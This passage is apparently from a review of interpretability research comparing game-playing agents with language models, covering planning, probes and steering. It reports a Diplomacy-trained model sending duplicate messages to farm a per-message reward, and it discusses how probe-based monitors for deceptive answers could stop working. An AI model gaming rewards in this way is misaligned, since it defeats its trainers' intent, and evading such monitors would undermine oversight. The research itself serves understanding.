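If an agent predicts a return of 0.5, takes a step without reward and then predicts 0.8, the prediction error is +0.3 with $\gamma = 1$. Many algorithms use this error to correct the earlier prediction. Hilton and colleagues searched for similar jumps in the CoinRun agent's value estimate.

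Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning tasks in its prompt. The weights stayed fixed, so the model could improve only by using the record of earlier choices and rewards. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features that closely matched temporal-difference errors, and intervening on these features indicated that the model used them. Learning to predict text was apparently enough to produce these features.

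### Learning to play Diplomacy

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a language model whose training resembled that of a game-playing agent. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 235-billion-parameter model, on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. The model earned one point for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 points for each message it sent while units were moving, and it lost one point for each supply centre it lost.

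Yan and colleagues analyzed 6,400 game records from two training runs. They ran the records through a different model, Gemma, and labeled the text using a sparse autoencoder on Gemma's activations. They did not examine the internals of the model that played the games, so their features are evidence about what that model wrote, and only indirectly about its internal computation.

One feature showed that the player had started sending duplicate messages, a simple way to collect the 0.02 points. It had also started duplicating entries in its private diary, although these earned no points. A keyword search confirmed both patterns. Perhaps training had strengthened a general tendency to write things twice, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level, but testing this would require the player's own activations.

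The features also helped explain why one of the runs failed. Starting with the sixth batch of games, a classifier based on 20 features could distinguish the two runs, although their rewards stayed similar until the ninth. The difference came from a single feature for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. The failed run never learned to use that tool correctly. Two runs are too few to show how often such a difference would appear early enough to be a useful warning.

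Many features were less helpful to people. Yan and colleagues asked volunteers which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hint based on a feature. A hint about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28 points.

As a further test, they gave ten of the discovered behaviours as instructions to a model that had not been trained on the game. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006, but this is consistent with 20 games per condition rather than the ten they describe. With ten games, and if the published spreads are standard deviations, the p-value would be slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

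### From single outputs to trajectories

In a long game such as Diplomacy, a bad position may result from a choice made many turns earlier. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, argue that current interpretability methods are poorly suited to such failures. If an agent leaves a bracket out of a command, researchers can study the token where it went wrong. But if a user asks for a footballer's statistics from espn.com and the agent searches Google and ends up on Wikipedia, each command is valid and the mistake lies in the course of action.

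They identify three assumptions that often fail for agents:

- **A few parts of the network, at a few positions in the text, explain the behaviour.** An agent's choice may depend on the task, the page and its earlier actions all at once.
- **Researchers can compare two runs that differ in one respect.** After a single different action, the agent sees a different page and has a different history.
- **The explanation lies inside the model.** A website can change between two visits, so the same computation can succeed once and fail the next time.

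In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), the same four researchers examine one failure in detail. The position paper contains an earlier version of this experiment, so the case study illustrates their argument but does not test it independently.

### A web agent that invents page elements

The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on live websites. At each step it received a list of possible actions, and any action not on the list counted as a hallucination. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were hallucinations.

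A linear probe predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80 before the agent had written anything. Aghzal and colleagues then used a similar probe, from a later position in the text, to steer the agent. They also tried strengthening attention heads while weakening feed-forward layers.

| Intervention | Hallucinations corrected | Valid actions turned into hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the probe | 85% | 7% |
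| The same steering, with the action list in a new format | 58% | 7% |
| Best change to attention heads and feed-forward layers | 8.9% | 2.4% |

At these rates, steering would reduce hallucinations from 32.6% of all actions to about 10%. Merely replacing JSON, a structured data format, with a numbered list made the steering much less effective. The direction probably represents something about the original format as well as the coming mistake.

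Activation patching confirmed that the action list influenced hallucinations but did not show which property of the list was responsible. The relevant part of the input also varied, because in about half of the valid steps the agent had already used the same page element and could copy it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. A pretrained sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features did not help either, because the features that best separated hallucinations from valid actions had no clear connection to the behaviour.

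To create matched pairs for patching, Aghzal and colleagues removed the agent's chosen action from the list. The agent hallucinated in 38% of these cases. In the other 62%, according to the project page, it chose another valid action. Even when the agent hallucinated, the paired runs soon led to different pages.

These results support the claim that the failure is hard to trace to a few components. They are weaker evidence that the methods fail because the behaviour extends over many steps. Each hallucination is a single action, and a simple check against the list detects it. The early probe does not show that the mistake began in a previous step, because the activations it reads already reflect the current page. It may partly detect pages where the obvious action is missing. Researchers can also still explain the first different action in the 38% of pairs that worked, even though the later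 pages diverge.

Some of the difficulty also comes from using live websites. Rogers and colleagues could restart a simulated robot from a saved state, and researchers could do something similar with saved copies of web pages. The Sokoban studies used standard probes and edits to explain plans that extend up to 50 steps ahead, so these methods can in principle handle long behaviour. Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in toy environments, and their argument is strongest for open-ended settings, where nobody knows in advance which properties of the input matter.

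They also point out that no benchmark exists for mechanistic explanations of agents. Such a benchmark would need failures with known causes. Related work analyses an agent's record instead of its activations. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) proposes common labels for user instructions, tool outputs, memory and other parts of a record, to help identify which parts explain the agent's behaviour. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) looks for what led to an action even when nothing went wrong. If these methods can find the step where a failure began, researchers can start patching there.

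## Which findings about agents hold in language models

The universality hypothesis, that different networks learn similar features and circuits, is the main reason to expect that findings about small agents might hold in language models. Under its strong form, networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and connect them in the same way, so researchers could compile what *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls a kind of "periodic table" of features. Under its weak form, networks share a general type of solution but differ in the details.

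The evidence from small networks favours the weak form of universality. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) examined networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a list into one. All of them used a variant of the same algorithm, but even networks with the same architecture could learn different sets of representations, or the same ones in a different order. Other researchers reported that networks learn different circuits for modular addition, which seemed to be a counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the activations of these networks have equivalent geometry, so the circuits may be versions of a single solution. Whether two networks count as sharing a circuit therefore depends partly on how detailed the comparison is.

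How similar larger networks appear also depends on what researchers compare. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), only 1% to 5% of neurons matched across GPT-2 models that started from different random weights, but sparse autoencoder features were very similar across language models of different designs and sizes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists studies that found similar representations across architectures, supervised and self-supervised training, and vision and language models. The paper suggests that internal structure may mainly reflect the structure of the data. If so, the internal structure of a chess network should differ from that of a language model wherever chess differs from text.

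None of these comparisons involves an agent trained by reward. Even strong universality would not predict that a maze agent and a language model share circuits, because their tasks are not similar. Shared features might still be hard to understand because, as Bereska and Gavves point out, the abstractions on which networks converge need not match human concepts. More general findings could carry over, such as the kind of structure that training tends to produce or the way a method tends to produce misleading results.

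### Plans that nobody built in

The Sokoban agent learned to plan even though its network had no planning component. A language model might seem to need planning less, because it is pretrained only to predict the next token. It could write a rhyming couplet by choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls improvisation.

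In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and represents the computation of a model's feed-forward layers as a few active features. They found active features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "a powerful habit". When they injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

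The features also influenced words before the rhyme, such as the "like" that sets up the comparison with a rabbit. This is look-ahead, but not a plan for a whole sequence of words. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always choose the rhyme in advance.

Haiku is proprietary, so other groups turned to open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the activations is not enough, because a model can produce a very predictable sequence, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, without planning ahead.

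Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an", because "accountant" follows. The smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a". The 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Hanna and Ameisen found features that represent the coming noun. Switching these features off made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often got it wrong. Multiplying random features did not help.

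The same models showed little backward planning in couplets. Near the end of the second line, features representing that position made the models attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Steering the rhyme features changed the final word to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to it did not make that rhyme any more likely.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme at a single token at the end of the first line. After the model wrote the second line, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in that word again. If the second line had been leading up to the rhyme, the model should often find a word with that rhyme even without the first line. The models did so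 about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones, and every model did so more often than chance for ordinary lines.

The results may differ because Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model chose the last word, and Maar and colleagues did not. Continued steering may have led the model to a rhyme whatever the context, so the test by Maar and colleagues is more sensitive. But a vector made from lines ending in "night" and "light" probably also carries information about darkness and brightness, and a line about these subjects is more likely to end in "light" whether or not the model had already chosen a rhyme. The evidence that models choose "a" or "an" to suit the next noun is more consistent, because Maar and colleagues found it in all 23 models.

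Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, investigated where the model stores the rhyme. They ran pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other prompt's rhyme when they copied the activations from every layer at one position.

| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
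|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The middle column is not evidence of planning, since a model that improvises would also use the rhyme word. Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break as Haiku does. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They used only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B. The only other model size where it worked well was Gemma-2-9B.

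### How far ahead

Probes on a Sokoban-playing agent could predict pushes 50 steps ahead. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui found that language model probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similarly short planning horizon in written reasoning, except in tasks with a very regular structure.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured the limit with a task that requires looking ahead. Several branches of equal length leave a central node, and the model must name the first node on the branch that leads to a given endpoint. The branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace a whole branch before answering, and it must do this without writing out any steps.

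A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to look three steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, reached seven using examples in its prompt. The scoring was lenient, because a model was credited with a depth if it beat chance at just one of five branch counts. When Xu and colleagues let models write out their reasoning, the models solved 20-step problems after very little training.

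The models seem to be limited more by learning the strategy than by carrying it out. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, but models trained only on six-step problems never did better than guessing. Earlier researchers had taught small transformers to look at least 15 steps ahead by mixing easy and hard problems. The Sokoban agent probably had a similar advantage, because it earned reward for each box and some boxes start close to a target. It also runs its layers repeatedly and keeps its plan in memory between moves, whereas a language model has a fixed number of layers for each token.

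Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the training method matters too. During pretraining, the model continues from the correct "an" even if it would have written "a". In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistakes, which should put more pressure on it to plan. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on planning than their base versions. This is consistent with the suggestion, but instruction tuning usually includes imitation as well as reward, and the tuned models were also better at rhyming. A more direct test would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning on a task where an early word restricts a later one.

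### Right answers that later layers override

In some chess puzzles, Leela's middle layers rank the winning move first, but its later layers rank another move above it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt found something similar in language models in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, followed by a new item to classify. In some prompts, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way. For instance, every positive film review was labelled "negative".

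Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to see which label was predicted at each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after correct and incorrect examples. The two then diverged at a depth that was nearly the same for every dataset in a given model. Beyond that depth, accuracy after incorrect examples fell, which they call overthinking. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets, with and without the late layers.

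| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The gain is large only for GPT-J. For the other two models, it is small compared with the margins of error. But stopping early also helped Llama-2-7B on all 14 datasets, so the effect is not limited to one model.

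Removing only the late attention heads of GPT-J helped as much as removing whole layers, so Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that copy wrong labels. They scored each head $h$ by

$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i \in \text{same class}} a_i \; - \; \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i \in \text{other classes}} a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the attention from the new item to the label of example $i$, and $L$ is the number of possible labels. Suppose the new item is "beet", the earlier vegetables all have the label "sport", and there are three labels. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of vegetables and 0.2 on the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Switching off the five highest-scoring heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples, while switching off five random heads barely helped. The researchers had chosen the heads using a toy dataset, so it is good evidence of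 a general mechanism that they mattered on the others.

The overridden answer may not be the right one. A person who supplies 40 consistently swapped labels may want the swap, in which case the late heads follow the prompt and the early layers apply the ordinary meaning of the words. Telling the model that the examples contain errors and asking for the true label could remove this ambiguity. The same doubt doesn't arise with Leela, because the move it rejects wins.

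The resemblance is still fairly close. In both networks, late layers apply a tendency that usually helps (caution in Leela, following the context in language models), and countering it recovers some of the lost answers. Halawi and colleagues also saw signs of overthinking in a preliminary test of prompt injection, in which the input contains instructions meant to hijack the model.

More recent studies have mostly used probes. In one test from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with about 2% by chance. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that models encode the direction of cause and effect but fail to express it in their yes-or-no answers. These results are weaker evidence of an override. As Halawi and colleagues explain, the logit lens reads activations the same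 way the model's output does, while a probe can find an answer in a form the output never uses.

### Readable but unused information

A probe for the next box in Sokoban was fairly accurate, but edits based on it seldom changed the agent's move. The couplets are a similar case in language models. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the word after it, and this difference grew with model size. But patching the line break in these models had almost no effect. They suggest that the line break may pick up the rhyme simply because it attends to the previous word, without later computation using it.

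Brackets are a cleaner test because researchers know what the task requires. After "( [ ]", only the round bracket can be closed, so a network must track the most recent unclosed bracket. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes could also read how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two of them were in the hierarchy. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket ruined it. The two interventions are not quite comparable, because removing a direction can leave other copies of the information in place, but the result is consistent with the network computing more than it needs.

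A probe can also be a poor guide to where an intervention will have the most effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, could tell tasks apart at every layer, perhaps just from words such as "true" and "false". Intervening had the largest effect at layer 5, which the probe results gave no reason to single out.

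Conversely, a failed probe does not prove that a part of the network is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. Patching certain activations in the middle layers changed the count, although probes could read little about the count from them.

A monitor based on information the model does not use could stop working without any change in how the model behaves. Long and colleagues trained probes that could predict which answer a model would give when instructed to be truthful or deceptive. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders in the same setting to separate what such probes read from what drives the behaviour. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes a different remedy, predicting the activations from a set of candidate properties instead of predicting the properties from the activations. This shows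 how much each property contributes when several are correlated, but it doesn't test what the model uses.

The table compares the agent and language-model evidence for each lesson.

| Lesson | Evidence in agents | Evidence in language models | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks can form plans without being built to | A Sokoban agent stores long routes, and edits to them change what it does | Edits to a future word change the text before it in Haiku; open models choose "a" or "an" to suit the next noun | Good for short look-ahead, weak for long plans |
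| A network can compute a right answer and output another | Leela's late layers reject some winning moves | Late attention heads copy wrong labels that early layers would not have chosen | Fairly close, but the "right" answer is less clear in language models |
| What a probe can read may not be what the network uses | Edits based on an accurate Sokoban probe rarely work | Probes find rhymes and bracket depth where interventions have almost no effect | Strong |

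The last match, that readable information may go unused, is the strongest, partly because the claim is modest and a few clear cases can establish it. Training also puts little pressure on either kind of network to remove information that does no harm. The claim about plans is harder to transfer because it concerns what a network learns, which depends on the task.

### What probably does not carry over

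The Sokoban explanation relied on channels that line up with the board, and Leela has a fixed place for each square, but text has no such layout. In a couplet, the line break is the closest equivalent to a landing square, and most of the models that Ma and Rui tested don't use it. Few neurons match across GPT-2 models, which suggests that labels for individual units will seldom transfer, even between language models.

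Agents usually have few actions, so five labels per square were enough to describe a Sokoban plan. The models in Ma and Rui's largest comparisons choose among roughly 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, and many sentences can carry out the same intention. Researchers have handled this by choosing tasks that depend on a single word, such as "an" or a rhyme, so they know much less about how a model might plan an argument or a computer program.

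Games also offer a known best answer. Jenner and colleagues could select chess puzzles with one winning move, and a Sokoban level is either solved or not. Most text has no known best continuation. A couplet about a carrot can end equally well in "rabbit" or "habit", so researchers can't treat a change from one to the other as a mistake and trace its cause. When they need a definite answer, they tend to build artificial tasks like the branching graphs, and it is again unclear whether the results hold in ordinary use.

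If the diversity hypothesis is correct, language models should have more interpretable features than an agent trained on a single game, because their training text is more varied. But they are also far larger, which makes them harder to analyse. Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect every channel of their Sokoban network by hand, while the largest model that Hanna and Ameisen traced has more than 10,000 times as many parameters and needs a separately trained transcoder for each layer. A finding about a smaller model also may not hold for a larger one in the same family. For example, patching the line break had no effect in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 but redirected two thirds of the rhymes in the 27-billion-parameter version.
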